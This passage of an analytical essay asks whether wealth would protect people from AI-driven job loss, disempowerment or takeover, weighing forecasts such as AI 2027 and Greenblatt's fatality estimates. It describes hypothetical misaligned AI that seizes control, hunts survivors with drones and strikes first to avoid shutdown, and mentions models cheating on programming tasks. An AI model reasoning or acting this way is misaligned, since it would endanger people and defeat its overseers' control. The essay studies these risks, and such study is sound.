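$$C\left[(1+r)^t-1\right].$$

If money earns 5% a year, the $1,610 store of a year's food and fuel costs about $80 a year in lost returns, and a US$3 million house in New Zealand costs $150,000 a year if it stands empty and doesn't rise in value. An American founder who sells shares that were once worth almost nothing may also owe 23.8% in federal tax on nearly the whole sale, and so would have to sell about $26 million of shares to spend $20 million. Borrowing against the shares postpones the tax, if a bank will lend.

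People don't need to convert all their wealth into protection. Someone with $400,000 who puts $20,000 into supplies gives up about $1,000 a year in returns and keeps the other 95% invested for the more likely future in which no catastrophe happens. Most of a very large fortune can't be turned into protection for its owner. A billionaire might usefully spend $50 million on houses, supplies and staff, but it is hard to see what the next $500 million would add.

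Norman recommends the advice in Benjamin Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests building up large savings, because he expects wages to collapse, and taking on long-term debt at a fixed rate. He also suggests having a safe place outside the cities and citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AI, such as the United States or a close ally.

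Some of these measures help in almost any future, but the value of others depends on what happens. A fixed-rate mortgage is a good deal in a boom, and if the banks collapse, the borrower may keep the house without ever being asked to repay the loan. But if the borrower loses their job and the bank survives, the bank takes the house, so the debt is safe only for someone with enough savings to cover it. American citizenship might bring a share of AI profits, but a New Zealand passport would be more useful in a nuclear war.

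*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a forum post, points out that savings make no difference if AI kills everyone or makes everyone extremely rich. They matter in outcomes between those two, particularly if AI takes away people's incomes slowly while banks and courts are still open.

### When nobody needs to hire people

Suppose AI systems and robots replace nearly all workers over ten or twenty years, without an attack or a plague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford what they need to survive. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people who enter this period with little saved could end up unable to support themselves. The job losses would become an AI catastrophe only if most of these people then died,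 and that would happen only if neither governments nor owners fed them.

Owners might do very well, because money would buy results more reliably than it does now. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Good engineers are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. An AI engineer has none of these drawbacks, because anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy.

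Everyone else would lose their bargaining power because, as Frase argued, the owners could do without them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Owners would still control resources, while other people would depend on benefits or charity. Scott Alexander sets out this argument before disputing it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his account of it, people with equally good AI advisers would also all earn the same return, so their ranking by wealth would not change.

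Charity might be enough to live on. If American billionaires own $6 trillion, 1% of that is about $7 for each person on Earth. If their wealth doubled seven times, 1% would be nearly $1,000 per person, and after 16 doublings it would be nearly half a million. But the billionaires might not give it, and people could starve before even the seventh doubling.

How much would someone need to own to live without wages or gifts? If necessities cost $c$ a year and their price rises at a rate $g$, while investments return $r$, savings last for ever if they are at least

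$$K=\frac{c}{r-g}.$$

With $c$ at $20,000, returns of 5% and steady prices, $K$ is $400,000. If the price of necessities rises 4% a year, $K$ is $2 million. If it rises faster than investments grow, no fortune will last forever. With prices rising at 10% and returns still at 5%, $400,000 lasts about 14 years, $3 million about 43 years and $1 billion about 156 years. An ordinary person with a few weeks' expenses in the bank runs out in a few weeks. So if necessities become unaffordable gradually, comfortable savings make a large difference, but having $1 billion instead of $3 million matters only to someone who lives for more than another 43 years.

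### Owners who lose control too

The price of necessities could rise faster than the value of investments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies serve people mainly because they need people's work and spending. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. As AI replaces workers and makes more of the decisions, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, even if no AI plots against anyone.

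In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms but own and control a shrinking share of everything. In the harsher version, where $g$ exceeds $r$, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making goods for human customers, who matter less every year. Entertainment might be almost free while food is unaffordable.

Owners could also lose their property without anyone taking it by force. If markets move too fast for people to follow, investors can't tell whether a company run by AI is paying them what it owes. Courts and police that depend on AI may have little reason to take up their complaints. Parliament, or whatever replaced it, could tax land according to what it would earn as the site of a data center. Most householders couldn't pay that tax and would lose their homes, even though property law would remain formally intact.

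Many French noble families kept much of their land through the Revolution, although the nobility is often cited as an example of owners who lost their capital in a change of regime. Those who fled abroad were most at risk, because the state confiscated and sold the estates of émigrés. An owner sheltering from AI in New Zealand could have a similar problem with assets in California. A modern owner might also lose property without the open force used against the nobles, through rules too complicated to contest or because AI had made forged records so convincing that nobody could prove who owned what.

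Kulveit and his colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how fast any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. That seems a real weakness, because hundreds of millions of hungry voters might well interrupt the process, at least while governments still needed them. But Kulveit fairly criticizes the other side in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, where he says economists tend to change a few numbers in their models and assume that the structure of society stays the same.

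Alexander thinks governments are fairly likely to step in. Voters who accepted large fortunes while the economy needed capitalists might be less willing to accept them once billionaires no longer work and might live forever. A high enough wealth tax would eventually make everyone equal. Governments could also restrict what money can buy, as they do when they ration food. Either policy would reduce the survival advantage of wealth by keeping other people alive.

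A middling fortune, such as $300,000 in shares, would help its owner only in a world where power is concentrated enough to shut billions of people out, but the few hundred richest people, or the insiders who control the AI, still respect small shareholders' holdings. Such a world is possible, but it sounds unstable.

### Could people pay a superintelligence?

So far, the owners' main rivals have been other people and the market. A superintelligence with its own aims could simply take what it wanted, unless leaving people alone were worth more to it. Let $v$ be the yearly value to the AI of trading with a group of people, and $\ell$ what it could get each year from their land, energy and materials. Let $F$ be the yearly cost of taking these things, including any harm to its dealings with other AIs. A purely self-interested AI leaves the people alone only if

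$$v+F>\ell.$$

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the left side would be far too small. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is his response to the idea that an AI with a whole solar system to use would not need the Earth. The planet catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares sparing that light to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault does not do for everyone who would like $77. Arnault also wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

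Economists' standard reply is the law of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better at making everything, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well and trades for the rest. People could therefore have something to sell to an AI that beat them at every task. Yudkowsky accepts the law but points out that it assumes both sides exist. Under the law, a person's work has some value, but not necessarily enough to cover the cost of keeping that person alive. The horses in Leontief's comparison could likewise still pull carts, but that work no longer covered their keep. Suppose the land and power that support one person could earn an AI $50,000 a year, and the person's work is worth $2,000 a year to it. The two could trade, but the AI would still gain $48,000 a year by taking the land and power, minus the cost of taking them.

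Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about $v$. They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong aims will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI, expecting this, has a reason to strike first. Suppose each side gets 5 from peace and 1 from open war, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 6 and leaves the opponent with 0. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to war.

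Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to enforce it, but billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, would make peace more valuable. If trade raised the value of peace from 5 to 20 in the example, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be worthwhile. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so trust would still matter. The increase also depends on people having something AIs want to buy, and Salib and Goldstein think that could remain true for much longer than most people expect.

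### Property law among machines

Another group of arguments relies on $F$, and would work even if people had nothing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values* on Overcoming Bias. Someone choosing a country to retire to needs the locals to obey the law, but not to share their values or want their labour. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their investments in a world they no longer ran, if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people.

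Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs might respect human property even if they could seize it. He compares this to Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. In Assadi's view, they hold back mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed and Lenin had to retreat from the policy. Similarly, AIs that saw other AIs take human property would have reason to fear losing their own.

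*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's minds, which people could not do. The article compares leaving most of the world in human hands to founding a city where the law gives mice most of the property. Nobody can say when such an arrangement would end, but few people would expect it to last.

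Alaska is a weaker example than it looks, because no obvious line separates Alaskans from other Americans. If Congress could seize Alaskans' property, it could do the same to people in any other state. Humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so an AI could be confident that seizing human property would not put its own at risk. Assadi replies that AIs will probably join the economy gradually, in companies that mix people and machines, and that useful alliances would then include both. He concedes that his argument fails if a single AI pulls far ahead, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property law. He puts the chance of a rapid burst of AI self-improvement at only 5–10%, and anyone who thinks it is more likely has less reason to trust property law.

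Some historical evidence supports his view. Conquerors have usually left the conquered with part of what they owned. The British did not confiscate all property in India, for example, and some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, however, British settlers met people with far simpler technology and no shared legal system, killed many of them in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi infers from this that the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a weak one.

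*Give AIs a stake in the future* compares humans to American pensioners. A worker on a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support the old, not out of any special fondness for them, but because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw. But pensioners vote, and the worker expects to be old one day. A commenter on the essay doubts that any group has clearly kept its political power after losing all its economic power.

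In all these arguments, a rich person would have more for an AI to take. A billionaire's data centres and land raise $\ell$ much more than a tenant's flat does. But wealth helps if the AI takes only part of what people own, a possibility that AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) lists as "non-total expropriation". After a 99% loss, someone with $1 billion would still have $10 million, while someone with $400,000 would have $4,000. Wealth could also still count if a hostile AI isn't the one deciding. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* expects AI that follows its company's published rules to leave the present economy largely in place, because nobody would have time to replace it. Other commenters reply that today's models already break their rules by cheating on programming tasks, and that a company could rewrite the rules in its own favour.

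### When ownership would protect someone

Ownership keeps a person alive if somebody still enforces the claim, and if food and shelter are still for sale at a price the income can cover. Let $h$ be the chance that both conditions hold, and $s$ the chance that governments or donors support people who own nothing. If the two are independent, and the owner can fall back on the same support as everyone else, the survival advantage is

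$$A=h(1-s).$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody enforces the claims, and a 70% chance that necessities are then affordable, so that $h$ is 42%. If people without property have a 30% chance of support, the advantage is about 29 percentage points. If that chance rises to 90%, the advantage falls to about 4 points. If a system with no use for people takes control, then however much the owner's shares were worth, $h$ is close to zero and so is the advantage.

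Shareholders' chance of being paid is probably linked to everyone else's chance of being fed. A government strong enough to make an AI company pay its shareholders could also tax the company to feed everyone else, and most democracies would probably do both. Wealth would therefore give the largest advantage where the law protects owners but lets other people starve, though owners there would also need protection from the people who were starving.

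## AI takeover: how many would die and whether anyone could hide

People whose property rights are no longer enforced can still try to hide. But after a takeover, the AI could search for them, or make the Earth uninhabitable without searching. This is roughly why Beckstead put runaway AI in his "overkill" class.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI systems can't make humanity lose control of them. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) relays this conclusion but also mentions recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, so the conclusion may soon be out of date.

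### Why money might make no difference

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues strongly that the rich would die too. The writer accepts that billionaires could survive most disasters by staying in a shelter until the danger passed, but says that after a takeover it would never pass, because the AI would have remade the outside world for its own purposes and left nothing there that people need.

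The shelter would also depend for parts and staff on an economy that the AI either ran or had shut down. The billionaire "will simply be the last human to die". The AI could read any record of the shelter's location, so it would probably know where to look, and it would have anticipated the owner's precautions. Many owners wouldn't reach their shelters in time anyway.

A. Nobody also explains why the AI would bother to kill a few survivors. Given enough time, even one survivor might start a chain of events that destroyed the AI, so a rational AI would remove that risk however small it was.

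*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of the next few years with two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China each hand more and more control to misaligned AI. In 2029 the two countries' systems agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe is safe. By then most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and early investors in the AI's factory zones are trillionaires. For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. It then kills most people within hours because they are too much of an obstacle. Drones kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

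The trillionaires die along with everyone else. The story contains a clear warning, but its timing would make it hard to use. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo saying that the leading company's AI may be misaligned. Someone who moved to a remote island that week would have waited more than two and a half years for the attack. Most people would probably have gone home before then, since the news in the meantime was of new medicines and rising share prices.

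*AI 2027* shows how the argument fits together, but a story can't show that drones would find everyone. Each step needs its own support.

### Deaths that nobody intended

An AI could kill people without wanting them dead. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs that don't care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), he points out that plants and animals contain energy an AI could use. The Sun contains far more, but if the AI surrounded it with collectors, the Earth would freeze. A completely indifferent AI could take energy from both sources.

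Industry could also expand much faster than it ever has. The human economy doubles roughly every 20 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double at least that fast. Populations of some plants and insects double even faster, in weeks.

A rough calculation shows how soon this would become a problem. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The number of doublings needed for industry to use as much power as the Earth absorbs is

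$$n=\log_2\frac{120{,}000}{20}\approx 12.6.$$

With one doubling a year, that takes less than 13 years. With one a month, it takes about 13 months.

Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat. If that power came from nuclear fusion or from collectors in space, releasing that much heat on Earth would raise the average temperature by about 50°C. Even a tenth as much, reached after just over nine doublings, would add 6 or 7°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would take up farmland.

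No one could wait this out in a private shelter. Ventilation can't cool a bunker once the air outside is hotter than body temperature, and the people inside would have nowhere to grow food when their stores ran out.

Many forecasters doubt that AI could kill everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called killing all but 5,000 people "incredibly difficult". Some forecasters thought that people in remote places would survive an attack, and that the AI might leave them alone because they posed no threat. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, his team found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and thought a pandemic was more likely to cause it than nuclear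 war or climate change.

These doubts are reasonable about a single attack, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. The AISafety.info article compares an AI in control to a new technological civilisation, whose growth, unlike an explosion, isn't limited to one area. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI that had taken control wouldn't need to hurry, because it would probably keep control and could spend billions of years on its plans. A reindeer herder in Siberia might outlive a billionaire in San Francisco by several years and then die of the same heat or hunger as the last people in the bunkers.

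### Looking for the last survivors

An AI that already ran the world's factories might need few of its resources for a deliberate search. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A million drones each surveying ten square kilometres a day would cover it in 15 days. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

People deep underground would be harder to see, but bunkers need air and give off heat. Building or buying one also leaves records. County planning documents mention Mark Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii, and a bunker company keeps a list of its customers. Someone living in a cave with basic supplies leaves much less evidence, so wealth may make a person easier to find. A submarine crew would be even harder to find than the person in the cave, but only until it had to restock its food.

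Whether the AI would search for survivors would depend partly on how dangerous they were. Soares considers people's weapons less of a threat to the AI than their ability to build a second superintelligence, which could be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them well enough to prevent this. That is a good reason to stop eight billion people who still have chip factories, but a much weaker reason to hunt down a family with a well and a few sacks of wheat, whose descendants would need generations to make a computer chip.

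Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thinks even humanity as a whole would pose little threat to a very powerful AI. He estimates that by using far less than a trillionth of its resources, the AI could keep people's chance of seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Another commenter expects that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If so, A. Nobody's argument about tiny risks is much weaker. But killing everyone would also take very few resources, so even a slight preference about whether people lived could determine the outcome.

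Other AIs might be hostile only to some people. A post on an online forum sorts them by whom they would kill and suggests a response to each kind:

| Whom the AI is hostile to | What the post suggests | What money might add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but it wants their atoms | Go far away, perhaps by boat or to a place with few ores | Some extra time |
| Particular people who threaten it | Stay harmless and don't build AI | Nothing, or a disadvantage for an owner of data centres |
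| A large group, such as one nation | Move to a neutral country | A visa, a ticket and savings to live on |
| All humans | Accept the AI's rule and adapt to it | Almost nothing |

Money would help most in the third case, which resembles past genocides that some people escaped by crossing a border. The post's example is an AI that a dictatorship has ordered to kill its enemies, so it would be a takeover only if the AI then disobeyed the dictatorship too. A commenter doubts the advice about staying harmless, because people kill plenty of harmless ants. To be safe, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than the resources they used, or killing them would have to use more resources than it freed.

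### Would human defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* makes the attack far too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he complains that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the story have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

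He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people to quarantine at once by a factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so with these defences each case would lead to fewer than one new case and the outbreak would die out.

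Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war easily. His numbers don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks neither could kill everyone so suddenly. He says collective defences would work only if Consensus-1 didn't control all local security forces, couldn't hack every country's defences at once, and hadn't persuaded people that they had nothing to defend themselves against. But even imperfect defences might deter an attack, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk one that was likely to fail in part.

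In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could block any particular attack if it had a strong company behind it. He doubts such an AI would exist, because by the time of the attack in the AI 2027 scenario, power is too concentrated and nobody has worked out how to make AI loyal to people. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

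Others in the discussion disagreed about whether a six-month lead in software would matter. Tom Davidson, who also wrote about AI-enabled coups, pointed out that it might not, because factories and equipment take years to build. Abram Demski thought Buterin had overlooked who would design the filters and sensors. In the story, all the best AIs are on the same side, and they could supply defences that didn't work. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead.

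Demski's objection seems the most serious. A rich family could buy the best air filter and still have no way to check the software that controlled it. A simpler filter with a basic fan would be safer, but it wouldn't protect them from a drone.

If Buterin is right about deterrence, there may be no attack, and rich and poor would both survive. If an AI attacked anyway and partly failed, wealth could matter more. Kokotajlo concedes that the real event might be "something more like a messy war" than the quick victory in his story. Some cities might then hold out for months, and a family with a good mask, a year's food and a house far from the fighting would have better odds than a family without them.

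### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His definition of a takeover excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with people and then largely honour those deals. He counts it as death if someone is changed without their consent so much that they become a very different person. Extinction means that a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, so a billionaire who survived the first ten years in a bunker could still count among the dead.

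Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |
| AI that wants to kill or drastically change people | 4% | An 8% chance of very many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The averages include the extinctions, and some of the same people could die from more than one cause, so the tolls don't simply add up. Greenblatt rounds the total chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives

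$$0.25\times 100\%+0.75\times 35\%\approx 51\%.$$

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much an AI would lose by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. An AI that planned to use the resources of many galaxies would lose less than a billionth of them through such a delay. Christiano estimates the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he points out that people happily spend more than that on all sorts of causes.

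An AI that cared only very slightly about people might still keep them alive. It could have picked up that concern in training. Others, such as aliens it met later, might also offer it something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. He estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to spare people.

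A small reason might not be enough. An impatient AI could find a month's delay very expensive. Several AIs racing for resources might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. Or an AI might mildly prefer that people lived but never get round to doing anything about it, as organisations often neglect cheap, minor goals. Greenblatt gives these problems about a 20% chance, so the chance that a small reason exists and is enough is about

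$$0.85\times 0.8=68\%.$$

He raises this estimate slightly because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. Even an AI that spared people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters, because keeping the Earth habitable would take more resources than keeping a building habitable.

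An AI's slight concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people because it would find it harder to win otherwise. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many. But an AI might avoid killing people while it still needed human allies, and he has pointed out that human coups often kill few people. One critic replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI might not need.

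He has revised these estimates before. Commenting on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later cut this to about 20% and gave a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half.

### Reasons to expect more deaths

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts much of his reasoning but gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about humans even a little. The commenter argues that people who could make an AI value humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 10–15% leaves only about a 10% chance that a small reason exists and is enough.

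Another critic questions what "caring slightly" means. A billionth of the resources an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI with a slight liking for humans might similarly take the extra galaxy every time. Greenblatt answered that he means a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. He thinks most people have this kind of concern and wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. Even if he is right about people, that is weak evidence about AI, which could acquire its aims very differently.

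A third critic puts expected deaths, given a takeover, at about 89% of humanity because they think a death toll in the middle is unlikely. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. An army may protect civilians until it is defeated and then be unable to prevent a massacre, and hospitals may keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of beds.

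The same critic compares a takeover to an air crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill about half the passengers, and perhaps only a narrow range of AI abilities and aims would kill about half of humanity. But passengers all hit the ground together, while people in a takeover would be in very different places. Plague killed about a fifth of Londoners in each of several outbreaks, which suggests that a disaster moving through a varied population can easily kill a substantial minority of it. The comparison fits better if the AI has already won than if it is still fighting.

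The critic also warns against assuming that a rogue AI would calculate carefully. Today's systems often misbehave after losing touch with the facts or adopting a malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if sparing them would have taken less effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an even higher toll. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody should plan on it. This warning is sound advice about whether to build superintelligence, even if Greenblatt's numbers are right. But the difference between a 25% and a 99% chance of extinction matters a lot to someone deciding whether to buy a bunker.

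### The most that wealth could do

Wealth can prevent only the deaths in takeovers that leave survivors. Let $x$ be the chance of extinction given a takeover, $m$ the average share of people who die otherwise, and $f$ the fraction of those deaths that wealth could prevent among the rich. The survival advantage is then

$$A=(1-x)\,m\,f.$$

If wealth prevented all of these deaths, $f$ would be 1 and the advantage would be at its maximum, $(1-x)m$. With Greenblatt's figures, that maximum is 0.75 × 35%, or about 26 percentage points.

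A fifth is a more plausible value for $f$, though still a guess. Suppose half of the 26 points come from attacks and failed takeovers, and that masks, stockpiles and distance prevent 40% of these deaths among the rich. Suppose the other half come from industrial expansion, and wealth prevents none of those deaths. The advantage is then 13 × 40%, or about 5 points.

The ceiling is lower for the critic who expects 89% deaths. That critic gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. If these two outcomes cover every takeover, the first makes up 78% of takeovers and the second 22%. If the second kills half of humanity on average, it contributes about 11 of the 89 percentage points.

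| View | Extinction, given a takeover | Ceiling | Advantage if wealth prevents a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% | 26 points | 5 points |
| The critic at 89% | 78%, counting a tiny remnant | 11 points | 2 points |
| The commenter who doubts AI would care | About 90% | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to 100% | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The third row is based on two assumptions that don't come from the commenter: everyone dies if the AI has no sufficient reason to spare people, and 35% die otherwise.

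Greenblatt's average also includes takeovers that aren't AI catastrophes because hardly anyone dies. His revised figures under Soares's post give a rough idea of the catastrophes alone. If 40% of takeovers kill more than half of humanity and 20% kill more than 99%, half of the catastrophic ones leave at least 1% of people alive. If an average of 75% of people die in that half, and wealth makes no difference in the other half, the ceiling is 37.5 points. Preventing a fifth of the deaths would then give an advantage of 7.5 points. This is higher than 5 points because, without the mild takeovers, there are more deaths to prevent on average.

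A smaller $f$ is easy to justify, because the AI might search every bunker, and the people inside would then gain only the time it took to reach them. A value much above a fifth is harder to justify, because it would require private equipment to work against an opponent that could study it before attacking.

### Survivors the AI chooses

The people who survive a takeover may be the ones the AI decides to keep. In a second essay, A. Nobody writes that humans could realistically survive an AI devoted to a single task only as its caretakers. If the AI wanted people to repair machines after a failure it couldn't fix itself, a power-station engineer would be more useful to it than an investor. It could also train anyone it chose, or breed new caretakers and let the present population die.

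An AI might keep a sample of people to study or to sell to aliens. If it chose 10,000 at random out of 8.2 billion, each person, rich or poor, would have a one in 820,000 chance of being kept. The world has roughly 3,000 billionaires, so the expected number of billionaires in the sample would be about 0.004. Choosing people for their health or genetic variety would help some of the rich, but with so few places the advantage would be negligible.

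Wealth would also give no advantage if the AI spared everyone. Greenblatt thinks an AI could build shelters and move people into them before its industry ruined the Earth. A rich person already hiding underground might even miss the evacuation, or refuse to leave because they suspected a trick.

Wealth could put someone at greater risk during an AI takeover. The writer A. Nobody expects billionaires to be among the first to die. That seems plausible for the few who own data centres or could persuade a president to shut them down. The AI's rich allies might be safe for a while, as they would be with human plotters who still needed them. In *AI 2027*, trillionaires prosper under the AI Consensus-1 until it no longer needs people's cooperation.

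### Living a little longer

A shelter might still buy its owner some time. Suppose an AI isn't searching hard, but each year there is a 20% chance that its machines come across a particular bunker and kill the people inside. The chance of surviving for $t$ years is

$$0.8^t,$$

which is 33% after five years and about 1% after 20. If everyone outside had died in the first week, a comparison after one year would show an advantage of 80 percentage points for the people in the bunker. After 20 years it would have almost disappeared.

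The extra years could be worth having, even if they ended in extinction. Survivors would spend them underground with a shrinking store of food, no doctor unless one was already inside, and probably no news of anyone else. A 30-year-old with ten years' supplies would die at about 40 unless the AI changed its plans, while a 75-year-old might die of old age before the food ran out.
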